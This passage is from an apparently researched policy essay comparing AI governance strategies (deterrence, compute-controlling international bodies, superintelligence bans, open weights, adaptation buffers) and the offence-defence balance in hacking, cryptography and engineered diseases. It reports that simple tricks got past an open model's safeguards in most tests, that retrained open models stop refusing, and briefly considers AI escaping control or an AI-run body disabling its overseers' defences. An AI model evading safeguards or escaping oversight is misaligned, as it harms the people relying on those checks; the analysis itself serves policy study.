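A strike could escalate into a war. Many American data centres are in Northern Virginia, close to Washington, and a missile attack there would be hard to present as a limited warning. Cyberattacks are less provocative, but they may also do less damage. Leaders who fear a nuclear war might decide not to strike at all, and a rival who expected that would no longer be deterred.

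Plan A would do better on all four. Public research would help with detection, declared sites would show who owned each project, codes would make the chips easy to disable, and data centres abroad would reduce the risk of war. But the plan would not guarantee that anyone was willing to act. The researcher Tom Davidson points out that once an economy depends on AI, destroying a rival's data centres and losing your own in return would be ruinous. A country might break the deal expecting nobody to respond, and it would then have all the chips built since 2029.

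Kokotajlo replies that destruction should bring heavy losses, so that governments don't threaten it over a trade dispute. He argues that a government that decides not to use it presumably thinks the other side's project will probably turn out well. Its restraint is reassuring only if it has judged the risk correctly, and he thinks misjudging that risk is the most likely way for Plan A to fail.

Davidson would rather limit new data centres and let companies improve their software. If the deal collapsed, companies would need years to build more chips. Kokotajlo would be happy with this version but sees two drawbacks. First, governments can destroy chips but can't undo the discovery of an algorithm. Second, limiting data centres would leave less spare computing power for safer methods that are, say, ten times less efficient.

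### Giving most of the chips to one body

*AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence* argues that neither MAIM nor a treaty would end competition. Even if two countries had equally good AI, each would fear falling behind if the other used it more aggressively. Both might therefore replace officials and soldiers with AI and weaken democratic checks that slowed them down.

The proposal, called the Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy, would put most frontier compute under an International Organization Controlling Compute Resources. The organization would develop AI at a few remote, guarded sites and monitor how members used it. The organization resembles MAGIC, the single international developer that Hausenloy and colleagues proposed, but its members would keep independent means of stopping it. About 30% of the members acting together could switch off the chips. As a last resort,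 any state with suitable missiles could destroy a site.

With 20 members, six could shut down a dangerous project even if the other fourteen wanted it to continue. So a would-be dictator would have to win over or intimidate at least fifteen governments to keep a project running. But the same rule would let six governments halt the world's most important AI services over an unrelated quarrel. The proposal allows a threshold above 50%, which would reduce that danger but make it easier to protect a harmful project.

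If the organisation turned against its members, the members would face an opponent with most of the world's computing power and the best AI. Their switches and missiles would protect them only if that AI couldn't disable those defences first. The proposal would limit what the organisation may use its AI for, but governments would have to enforce those limits early.

Setting up the organisation could also be dangerous. The proposal recommends that European states press others to join, partly by announcing in advance what kinds of AI project might lead them to intervene. This is meant to prevent a later crisis in which Russia, for example, might fire missiles at American data centres to stop the United States from becoming dominant. But threatening countries to make them join could start such a crisis earlier.

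### Forbidding superintelligence

A stricter treaty would ban everyone from building superintelligence, so no rival could win by building it first. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, argues for this in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He thinks the greatest danger comes from AI that combines high intelligence, broad abilities and the freedom to act on its own. People could still build useful tools that lack at least one of these. He proposes legal limits of 10²⁷ operations for training a model and 10²⁰ operations per second for running one, along with strict liability for developers of the most dangerous systems.

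The campaign group PauseAI would allow the most advanced training to resume once scientists and the public were confident that it was safe. The proposal *A Narrow Path* would ban superintelligence for about 20 years and also forbid AI that substantially improves other AI. Under a ban, regulators would not have to decide whether each more capable model was safe, as they would under Plan A. Kokotajlo accepts that people who are very afraid of regulators' mistakes should prefer a shutdown. He also thinks a shutdown might do more than Plan A to prevent a concentration of power.

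Aguirre's limit on computing power, like MAGIC's, would have to fall as methods improved. *AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence* estimates that better methods let developers get about ten times as much from the same chips each year. At that rate, a model that would take 10³⁰ operations to train today would fit under Aguirre's training limit in three years. Eventually the limit could cover machines that ordinary universities and businesses own. Slowing research would help, but it would require controls on people as well as chips.

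A commenter on *What's the plan for Plan A legislation* thinks recent political momentum favours a shutdown, and finds Plan A's eventual handover to AI abhorrent. Kokotajlo's main objection to a shutdown is that it would probably not last. A new president might abandon it, and the race would resume with little progress on safety. One of the plan's modellers put the chance that Plan A's own deal would collapse or badly weaken by 2040 at about 50%, which is roughly a 6% risk each year over the eleven years from 2029. A shutdown with the same yearly risk would have about a 29% chance of lasting 20 years and a 5% chance of lasting 50. Kokotajlo says he might support a shutdown if he became convinced that such agreements could last for decades.

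## Wide access and stronger defences

Because any limit on computing power would have to keep falling, some people conclude that dangerous capabilities will reach criminals and terrorists whatever governments do. They want to use the time before then to make society harder to hurt.

### The adaptation buffer

Helen Toner, who works on AI policy at Georgetown University and used to sit on OpenAI's board, makes this argument clearly in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She accepts that AI may make it much easier to hack a power grid or release a new disease, that some people will try, and that one attack could kill millions. But she rejects Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's proposal in *Superintelligence Strategy* to keep such AI from malicious people indefinitely by tracking chips, guarding model weights and building safeguards into models.

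Her reason is that training the best model of the day costs more each year, while training a model with some fixed ability costs less. A government that wants to know who is close to AGI can watch the few largest computing clusters. But a terrorist only needs a model good enough to help with one weapon, and a model with an ability that once needed a world-class cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later.

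Toner imagines a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium. Inspectors would start by watching enrichment plants and end up suspecting anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Their controls would become more invasive and less effective.

She would rather use the adaptation buffer, the time between the first demonstration of a capability and its wide availability. In that time, governments know what attackers will soon be able to do. They could help power companies improve security, deploy new defensive software, and plan how the economy would recover from a major cyberattack. Against engineered diseases, they could screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment, watch for outbreaks, and prepare to make vaccines quickly. Many of these measures don't involve AI.

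Toner also wants to lengthen the buffer. Developers can keep new capabilities private for months or years, and they can spot dangerous ones sooner, for example through trials that measure how much a model helps people make biological weapons. She doesn't object to delay as long as somebody uses the time. She suspects that many supporters of non-proliferation privately want much the same, because they expect AI to advance so fast that the controls would matter only briefly. Many of them also worry at least as much about AI escaping human control, which her argument doesn't cover.

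### Defensive acceleration and resilience

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, reached a similar position in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He called it "d/acc", short for defensive acceleration. He argued that developers should speed up technologies that help people protect themselves, such as vaccines, cleaner indoor air and more secure software, and be more careful with technologies that help them attack others. The "d" can also stand for decentralised or democratic. Good ventilation protects people from a virus whoever released it, so people don't have to trust a central authority to decide who is dangerous.

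Buterin accepts that defences may not be ready in time. In January 2025 he suggested that, if legal liability proved too weak, the world should have a way to cut its available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. Large AI computers would need weekly approval from several international bodies. The approval would cover all of these computers or none, so the bodies couldn't use it to favour one company or country.

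The Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that AI is a "normal technology" that will change the economy slowly. They acknowledge in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that an attacker doesn't have to wait for that change. Their answer to misuse is resilience, the capacity of a system to withstand harm and adapt to it. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) sorts such measures into those that avoid a harmful use, defend against it or remedy the damage. For example, a law against selling hacking services would help avoid cyberattacks, a well-protected hospital network would help defend against them, and offline copies of patients' records would help remedy the damage.

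Kapoor and Narayanan are wary of restrictions that are based on predicted harms, burden people who haven't caused them and bypass the normal process of making laws. They give the example of encryption software, whose export the US government once restricted, opening a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Courts and officials later undid the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping. Kapoor and Narayanan think effective controls on AI would have to go further and cover both open-weight models and paid access to capable closed ones. They also think such controls are brittle, because a discovery that made models much cheaper to train could defeat them and leave a society that had relied on them unprepared.

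But resilience requires far more people to act. Legislatures have to find money, agencies have to cooperate, and schools, hospitals and small businesses have to change how they work, so a government could easily waste the whole buffer. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US federal government is bad at organising this work, and think that is partly why controls on a few companies look attractive.

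### How long the buffer lasts

Evaluators usually estimate the buffer by finding the first closed model that performed as well as a given open-weight model and counting the time between their releases. Epoch AI found that, on its general index, the best open-weight models had trailed closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. Bogaart and colleagues report that this gap was slightly longer than in October 2025.

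The gap between leading open-weight models and the frontier depends on what the tests measure. In July 2026, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), put the gap at four to seven months for hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI's American counterpart, CAISI (2026), tested one of the same models. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the hacking gap was broadly unchanged. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared scores for general ability.

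| Open-weight model | Ability tested | Closed model it matched | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | General | GPT-5.2 | 6 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Long simulated attacks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Nearly 7 months | AISI |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (November 2026) | General | Claude Fable 5.1 | 64 days | Raschka |
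| Kimi K3.1 Pro (November 2026) | Long simulated attacks | Claude Mythos 5 | About 5 months | AISI |

Kimi K3.1 Pro was about two months behind in general ability but five months behind in attacking simulated networks, so a general score is a poor guide to how long defenders have to prepare. Raschka also notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If they warn defenders then, the buffer is longer than these gaps.

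The largest open models need expensive servers, so publishing their weights does not immediately put them within everyone's reach. In 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier. A well-funded criminal group might therefore have a capability several months before a hobbyist does.

The cost of using a given capability also falls quickly. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) estimates that the price of running AI of constant quality drops by 71% a year. At that rate, a $1,000 attack like GLM-5.3's break-in to Firefox would cost $290 after one year, $84 after two and $24 after three. Epoch AI found that the price of reaching particular test scores has fallen even faster, by a factor of 9 to 900 a year depending on the test and score. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level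 science questions fell by a factor of 40 a year. The fastest declines were recent, however, and may not last.

The training compute needed to reach a given level of performance is also falling. In Epoch AI's data, the open-weight Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scored about the same as xAI's Grok 4, released the previous July. Kimi K2.5 used roughly 1% as much training compute, though the estimate for Grok 4 is speculative.

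### From Claude Mythos to a free download

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from commercial release (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first model that could build sophisticated attacks on software from start to finish by itself. Anthropic gave selected defenders early access, and they used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

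On 14 August the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The weights were due around 28 August, 143 days after Anthropic's announcement. At the end of September, Fasano and colleagues reported that GLM-5.3 could also build complete attacks, and that simple tricks got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests.

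By this measure the buffer lasted just under five months, but GLM-5.3 may not have fully caught up. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that in Z.ai's own tests, the model narrowly beat Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, at finding flaws but was well behind at exploiting hardened software, with 54% against 78%. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry estimated for Epoch that open-weight models trailed closed ones by six to seven months, which would put GLM-5.3 level with closed models that predate Mythos Preview.

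A more cautious end date for the buffer is 4 November, when the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro came out. The model performed about as well as Mythos 5 on three of AISI's simulated networks. Its release came 211 days after the announcement of Mythos Preview, so the buffer for this capability was between five and seven months. Defenders found thousands of flaws in that time, but a repair doesn't protect users until they install it, and GLM-5.3 exploited this delay in the Firefox experiment.

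### Openness as a check on a single holder

Open weights also make it harder for one company to control everybody's AI. A company can change a closed model or cut off a customer, but it can't take back a copy someone has already downloaded. AISI lists this as a benefit of open weights, along with data privacy.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares AI today to the early web, when one company tried to own the "front door". Mozilla gives the example of a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. Z.ai used a similar argument to promote GLM-5.3. Baptista and Chen report the company's view that smaller security teams and open-source developers should have advanced defensive tools, and that a few closed-model companies shouldn't control them.

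Published weights also let outsiders search a model for secret loyalties, but the search would be incomplete without enough information about the training data. Mozilla found that none of sixteen notable open releases came with the training data information that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

The usual reply is that downloading a model doesn't supply the chips needed to compete with a large developer. Toner compares someone who has eight chips in a basement to a frontier developer, whose cluster may contain hundreds of thousands. If the developer has 200,000 equally good chips and both run the same model, the developer can run 25,000 times as many copies, and only the developer can train a successor. Eight chips might be enough for a criminal who needs one attack to succeed, but they wouldn't be much use against a company trying to dominate a country. Open weights may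 therefore spread the ability to cause damage more than the ability to resist such a company.

Governments, universities and cloud companies could provide a better counterweight by running open models on their own large clusters. But American AI companies have the most chips, as security executive Pukar Hamal pointed out in Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). Everyone else would also be using a model several months old, which could be a serious disadvantage during an intelligence explosion, and would depend on a few developers continuing to give away models that are very expensive to train.

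### Releases that nobody can undo

The most serious objection to open weights is that a developer can't reverse a mistake. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) write in *Beyond the Binary* that open weights have "no undo button". If criminals misuse a closed model, its developer can ban them, add filters or withdraw the model. Once the weights are public, anyone can retrain the model to stop it refusing harmful requests, and copies can circulate forever.

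Developers also can't be sure what others will turn a published model into. Z.ai made GLM-5.3 solely by training GLM-5.2 further, which raised its score on the test of exploiting hardened software from 24% to 54%. The weights of GLM-5.2 had been public since June, so anyone with enough chips and skill could have tried something similar. A safety test before the June release would have measured only the lower ability.

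Some defences will take longer to build than the buffer lasts. Suppose a model that helps novices design a pandemic virus becomes downloadable six months after the first demonstration, while better vaccines and ventilation take three years. People would be exposed for two and a half years, because immune systems can't be updated overnight the way software can. Toner accepts that the buffer may be too short, and is pessimistic about a world that faces several new threats within a few years. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that a would-be bioterrorist still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, so governments can start now by screening DNA orders and tracking dangerous materials.

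Özcan and colleagues propose tiers of openness based on how safe a model has proved to be. Developers would publish an advanced model's weights only if they had credible evidence that they could manage the risks, and would otherwise restrict access. AI safety institutes and other specialists would set the thresholds, and governments would enforce them while investing in society's defences.

Z.ai did a mild version of this by delaying GLM-5.3's general release for two weeks while selected security partners could use it under controlled conditions. The delay made up about a tenth of the 143 days. OpenAI and Anthropic have gone further by requiring organisations to register before they can use the models most capable of hacking.

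Tiers work only if the least cautious developer respects them. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. This is the unilateralist's curse again. National laws wouldn't fully solve it, because the leading open-weight developers are Chinese. According to Mozilla, the US government considered a ban in the summer of 2026 but decided against it. Plan A's ban would also cover Chinese developers, but only if China agreed to the deal.

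Regulators could allow a developer to publish a model capable of hacking only after defenders had used it to find flaws in the most important software and users had installed the fixes. A similar condition is much harder to devise for a model that can design a pandemic, so its weights might have to stay private indefinitely.

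## Whether defence can keep up with attack

Each of the five positions depends on a guess about defence. People who want a single project tend to assume that a catastrophic attack or accident, once under way, will usually succeed. People who want wide access expect others with capable AI to stop most of them. The formula for repeated catastrophes, 1 − (1 − p)^(nt), left this out. To include it, suppose that the other projects stop a share d of the catastrophes that any one project would otherwise cause. Each project's yearly risk falls from p to p(1 − d), and the chance of at least one catastrophe among n projects over t years becomes:

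1 − (1 − p(1 − d))^(nt)

With p at 1%, three projects and ten years, the chance of at least one successful attempt is 26% if rivals stop none, 14% if they stop half, and about 6% if they stop 80%. A single project has no rival to stop it, so its risk stays at about 10%. Three projects are safer than one if d, the share of attempts that rivals stop, is above two-thirds.

The break-even value of d is roughly 1 − 1/n, so it rises quickly with the number of actors, reaching 97% for thirty and 99.9% for a thousand. A treaty between a few rivals could therefore work with mediocre defences, but wide access needs nearly perfect ones unless most of the extra actors are far less dangerous than a frontier developer. Whether defence can keep up divides the positions more than any other question, because good defences also make up for failures elsewhere. A stolen model or a broken treaty does limited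 damage if d is high, but if d is near zero, safety depends entirely on keeping n small.

A single project adds the danger that its holder seizes power. Call the chance of that over the whole period s, and count a permanent dictatorship as being as bad as any other catastrophe. The single project then avoids both with probability (1 − s)(1 − p)^t. Setting this equal to the several projects' chance of avoiding catastrophe gives the break-even point:

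s = 1 − (1 − p(1 − d))^(nt) / (1 − p)^t

| Share of catastrophes that rivals stop (d) | Risk with three projects | Chance of a seizure at which one project is equally risky |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 26% | 18% |
| 25% | 20% | 12% |
| 50% | 14% | 5% |
| 80% | 6% | None: three are safer even if s is zero |

These numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured p, d or s. Someone could also seize power in a world with three projects, so s stands for the extra risk of having just one. But the table shows how two people who fear dictatorship equally can still disagree. If both put s at 10%, the one who thinks rivals could stop nothing should choose a single project, and the one who thinks they could stop half should choose three.

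Defence may also work well against one kind of attack and badly against another. Suppose half of the 1% risk comes from hacking and half from engineered diseases, and defenders stop 90% of the hacking attacks but only 10% of the diseases. Then d is 50% overall, but 90% of the remaining risk comes from engineered diseases.

### When extra effort helps the attacker

AI lets both attackers and defenders do more, so it matters which side benefits when both grow at once. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) modelled ground invasions and cyberattacks. In both cases, growing investment by the two sides helped the attacker when investment was low and the defender when it was high. A small army leaves gaps in its border that an invader can walk through, but an army with enough soldiers can guard the whole border.

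War on the Rocks, a website on defence policy, describes a similar pattern in software. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and the attacker and the defender each find any given flaw with probability x. The defender repairs every flaw it finds, so the attacker can use only the flaws that it finds and the defender misses, which average 100x(1 − x). If each side finds 10% of the flaws, the attacker can use nine. At 50% it can use 25, at 90% nine again, and at 99% about one.

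The defender may not gain the advantage until both sides can find almost every flaw, because an attacker may need only one. If a system has 100 flaws and each side has a 99% chance of finding each one, there is a 63% chance that the attacker finds at least one that the defender missed. This assumes that the two sides search independently. If they use similar AI, they will tend to find the same flaws, and the defender will already have repaired most of what the attacker finds.

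All this works only where a defender can eventually close every gap. By contrast, an attacker can always build another missile, which the defender then has to stop too. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) notes that Garfinkel and Dafoe found large differences between military technologies, with missiles probably favouring attack. It adds that even an excellent model of proteins might not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker model, because finding a cure can be harder than doing the damage.

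Secrecy also has different effects in different fields. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) recounts an argument by the legal scholar Peter Swire that publishing software code helps defenders more than hackers. Software flaws are hard to keep secret anyway, and programmers who learn of them can fix them. An army that published a map of its land mines, by contrast, would learn little from outsiders and would help its enemy.

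*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that, even in software, an attacker who invests something will beat a defender who invests nothing, whatever the theory predicts for high levels of investment. Growth in AI could therefore make a large technology company safer while making a small hospital less safe.

*Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) models attackers who have to get past several defences before anyone detects them, and finds that a small change in the two sides' relative speed can matter as much as a huge change in the number of attacks. In a simplified case where attack and detection are equally fast, an attacker gets past each defence half the time, and past ten in a row about once in 1,000 attempts. If attackers become twice as fast while detection stays the same, they get past each defence two-thirds of the time, and past all ten about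 once in 58 attempts. Defenders can counter this by slowing everything down, for example by locking accounts or requiring a person to approve risky actions.

Between states, better defences don't always make people safer. *You don't understand the offense-defense balance*, a critique of defensive acceleration on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of anti-missile systems, which can be very destabilising. A country that can shoot down its enemy's missiles has less reason to fear retaliation if it strikes first. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a large advantage and worst at an intermediate point, where peace requires expensive armies and any war is large. A modest improvement in defence could therefore leave rival projects worse off.

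Maxwell Tabarrok argues that the offence-defence balance rarely changes, citing the lack of any long-run trend in the rate of deaths from conflict. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* objects that deaths don't measure the balance. Nuclear weapons, for instance, made it far easier to destroy a city, but fear of retaliation has kept countries from using them since 1945. Deterrence wouldn't protect against an attacker who doesn't care about retaliation.

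### What the hacking tests found

A hacker has to find a flaw in software and then turn it into a working attack. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) treats these as separate skills in its review of the public evidence on Claude Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic withheld from general release in April.

For the second skill, building attacks, Epoch combined about fifteen tests into one index and compared Mythos Preview with the trend since early 2025. The model was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months, so the jump in this skill was real. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

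The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. At 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws on record was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was also giving selected defenders up to $100 million in model usage, so they might have found many of the same flaws with older models and the same budget. A Mythos Preview report on curl, a heavily checked program for moving data between computers, contained one minor flaw and four false alarms. Curl's maintainers had already used several other AI tools. This is what we would expect from Garfinkel and Dafoe's theory at high investment, when a better model has little left to find.

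According to Epoch, the model's clearest advantages in this area were fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws were serious. Both help defenders, since a person usually has to check each report before anyone repairs the software.

By December the models could do much more. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with stronger defences than the one Mythos Preview had faced in April and no deliberate way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 attempts without human help. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the median attempt took 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 attempts that finished, at a median of 42.6 hours and $429. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, never succeeded. Mythos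 Preview, the first model to complete the institute's small, weakly defended network, had done so in 3 of 10 attempts.

The institute had spent five months building the network and expected it to last much longer. It also saw the models form hypotheses, run experiments and make their own tools, which no model had done in its earlier networks.

The target differed from a real company's network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that nobody was watching the network or responding to the attack, that the network was smaller than most companies' and had no real users, and that a setup mistake gave the models more access at the start than the institute intended. The result is therefore weak evidence about well-staffed defenders, but much stronger evidence about the many organisations with good equipment and nobody on duty at night.

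The institute also switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse to help with hacking. A criminal using the public version would have to get around those safeguards, but OpenAI's own staff might not. The test is therefore better evidence of what insiders could do with these models than of what paying customers could do.

Real products are still harder to break into than the simulated network. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, tested the model on real software and hardware. Its success rate was 63% on easy tasks and 39% on hard ones, up from 14% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any task in the top category, "Elite". This suggests that these models still could not break into the best-protected systems, though at this rate of improvement later models may soon be able to.

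### The wait for repairs

Users take time to install repairs, and GLM-5.3 exploited that delay in the Firefox experiment. The delay becomes more dangerous as AI finds more flaws. Suppose software makers publish 100 repairs a month and users take a month on average to install each one. At any moment, about 100 flaws are public but still open on a typical machine. If AI lets the makers publish 1,000 repairs a month and users are no quicker, about 1,000 are open. Attackers then have ten times as many flaws to choose from, even though the software is improving.

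The number of repairs has jumped. In November, Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said that big technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. The Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs most of the world's servers, had received over a thousand such repairs in a month. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks.

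Three weeks later, the NCSC reported a "marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. In Martin (2026), *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, the agency attributes the rise largely to freely available hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. The attackers exploited familiar weaknesses rather than new kinds of flaw, but they did so faster, more persistently and in more places. Organisations could have prevented many of these attacks with ordinary maintenance, so the evidence shows that many organisations lack good defences rather than that AI can beat good ones.

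Dave Chismon, an NCSC technology chief, expects attackers to keep this advantage for a while. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports him quoting the security researcher Halvar Flake's saying that attackers' problems are technical, while defenders' problems are political. An attacker whose AI makes a mistake can try again, but if a hospital's AI shuts down the wrong machine, a patient may die, so the hospital will want a person to approve what it does. The UK government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* says British officials are trying out frontier models in government cyber defence, but they have to find safe ways of using them first.

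AI has found widespread flaws in the small computers built into other devices, faster and more cheaply than people could (Geller, 2026, *AI found widespread IoT vulnerabilities more quickly and cheaply than humans could*). Critical infrastructure relies on many such devices. Some equipment takes years to repair, and an operator may have to interrupt a service or send an engineer to update a device. In August, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) lists hospitals and water treatment plants among the likely targets.

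### Replacing the internet's cryptography

Cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online data private and proves who sent it, is exceptionally slow to repair. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Because these weaknesses are in the mathematics itself, correcting a program's code won't fix them, and the affected methods have to be replaced everywhere.

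The US standards agency NIST has already approved replacements designed to withstand quantum computers, and the new weaknesses don't affect them. On 2 December, the US government urged organisations to switch as soon as possible, and eight companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the call in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to move their systems by the end of June 2027 instead of several years from now.

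So far this is a success for defence. The developers found the weaknesses, told the government, kept the methods secret and warned everyone else, and they see no immediate threat to the public. But two companies made such discoveries at about the same time, so a third may well make them too. Open-weight models have recently taken five to seven months to catch up with closed ones at hacking. If they took as long with cryptography, even two of the best-prepared companies in the world would finish switching only just in time, and a typical bank or local council would be late. If any of the weaknesses affect encryption, someone who has been recording private messages could still read the old ones even after the switch.

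Timing made a big difference in cryptography. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that Mythos Preview had helped to seriously weaken HAWK, a new method for digital signatures, and to improve attacks on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher. Neither result affected systems in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought there could be no better time for AI to become good at finding such weaknesses, because the world was still choosing its new methods and could discard bad ones. He made an exception for the possibility that AI would break all the hard mathematical problems that people might use instead, which would leave defenders with nothing to switch to.

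### Engineered diseases

The defender's slowest steps against a new disease come after the attack has begun. Doctors have to notice the outbreak, and then scientists have to develop a vaccine, test it and make enough of it. In 2020, regulators approved the first fully tested coronavirus vaccine about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, which was by far the fastest a vaccine had ever been developed.

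An epidemic can grow enormously before a vaccine is ready. Suppose doctors notice an outbreak at 100 cases and the number doubles every five days. If a vaccine takes 100 days, a target some governments have adopted, there would be 20 doublings and about 100 million cases before the first dose. If masks, clean air and isolation slowed the doubling time to 20 days, there would be 3,200 cases by then. Measures that work against any airborne disease can therefore save more people than a faster vaccine, and countries can prepare them in advance.

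These measures also matter because nobody can prepare a vaccine for every possible virus, whereas programmers can hope to repair nearly all the flaws in an important program. AI that helps attackers and defenders equally might therefore keep favouring attackers in biology long after it has begun to favour defenders in software. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study that suggests attackers already have the advantage and that AI may increase it. That is only one study, and the balance would be different in a country with clean indoor air and large stocks of good masks.

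How much AI helps an attacker is also uncertain. Models know a lot about laboratory work. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult practical questions published in 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 44%, while expert virologists averaged 22% on questions in their own specialities. But answering questions is easier than doing the work. In summer 2025, the research organisation Active Site ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted virology-related laboratory tasks with help from either AI or the internet alone. About 5% of those with AI completed the core set of tasks, compared with 7% of those without, a difference that could be due to chance.

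This result is reassuring about beginners using the models of mid-2025. But the group with AI did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, and the trial was too small to rule out a useful amount of help. It also can't show how much today's much stronger models would help someone with training, and one skilled person with bad intentions may be more dangerous than a hundred novices.

### Smarter attackers against more defenders

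Today's evidence comes from models that fall well short of superintelligence. Some people think that a superintelligent attacker would easily defeat weaker defenders, because it would use weaknesses that they couldn't even recognise. The new results in cryptography fit this fear. The weaknesses had always existed, and for decades experts had tried to break these methods without publishing anything similar. The December hacking test also fits, since GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time and a model only months newer succeeded every time. (The institute thinks Sol might have managed it with more time or computing power.)

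The usual reply is that defenders will have far more compute. That can make up for a model that is somewhat worse than the attacker's, but not for one that is much worse. Suppose one run of a defender's model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a particular flaw. Over 5,000 runs, the chance of finding it is more than 99%. If the chance per run is one in a billion, 5,000 runs will almost certainly miss it.

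Defenders do have advantages that don't depend on being more intelligent than attackers. They can examine their own code before they release it, while an attacker often sees only the finished product. They can also use AI to write software along with a mathematical proof that it is free of certain flaws. If the proof is correct, no attacker can find such a flaw, however intelligent, because none exists. The attacker would need another way in, such as bribing an employee or exploiting something the proof didn't cover. Similarly, a good air filter obstructs an airborne pathogen however intelligent the pathogen's designer was.

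Compute is also a good defence only against people who have less of it, and the leading AI developer may have the most. Suppose rivals can stop 80% of the catastrophes that two weaker projects would cause, but none that the leader would. The formula then gives a ten-year risk of 13%. Even perfect defence against the weaker projects would only reduce the risk to 10%, the same as with a single project.

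If nobody can stop the leading project from causing a catastrophe, probably nobody can stop it from seizing power either. The risk of dictatorship is then a weak reason to prefer several projects, although in this example a chance of a seizure above about 4% would otherwise be enough to favour them. Someone who expects an intelligence explosion to widen the gap between projects quickly should therefore count on much less protection from rivals than someone who expects steady progress.

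### Measuring defence

Researchers have measured attack far more than defence. Of the fifteen or so tests in Epoch's index, only one was specifically about defence, a Microsoft test in which models write rules for detecting attacks. High scores on the others show that attackers are gaining abilities, but not whether defenders are gaining them faster.

For hacking, the most useful next experiment would put human and AI defenders into a network like Zero Energy and vary how much each side can spend. In the military research that Cunningham (2025) surveys, one definition of the offence-defence balance compares the cost of the forces needed to take territory with that of the forces defending it. A similar measure for networks would show how much a defender must spend to offset each extra dollar spent on attack. The AI Security Institute plans to test separately how well models break into a network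 from outside and how well they move around once inside, which will at least remove the doubt that its setup error created.

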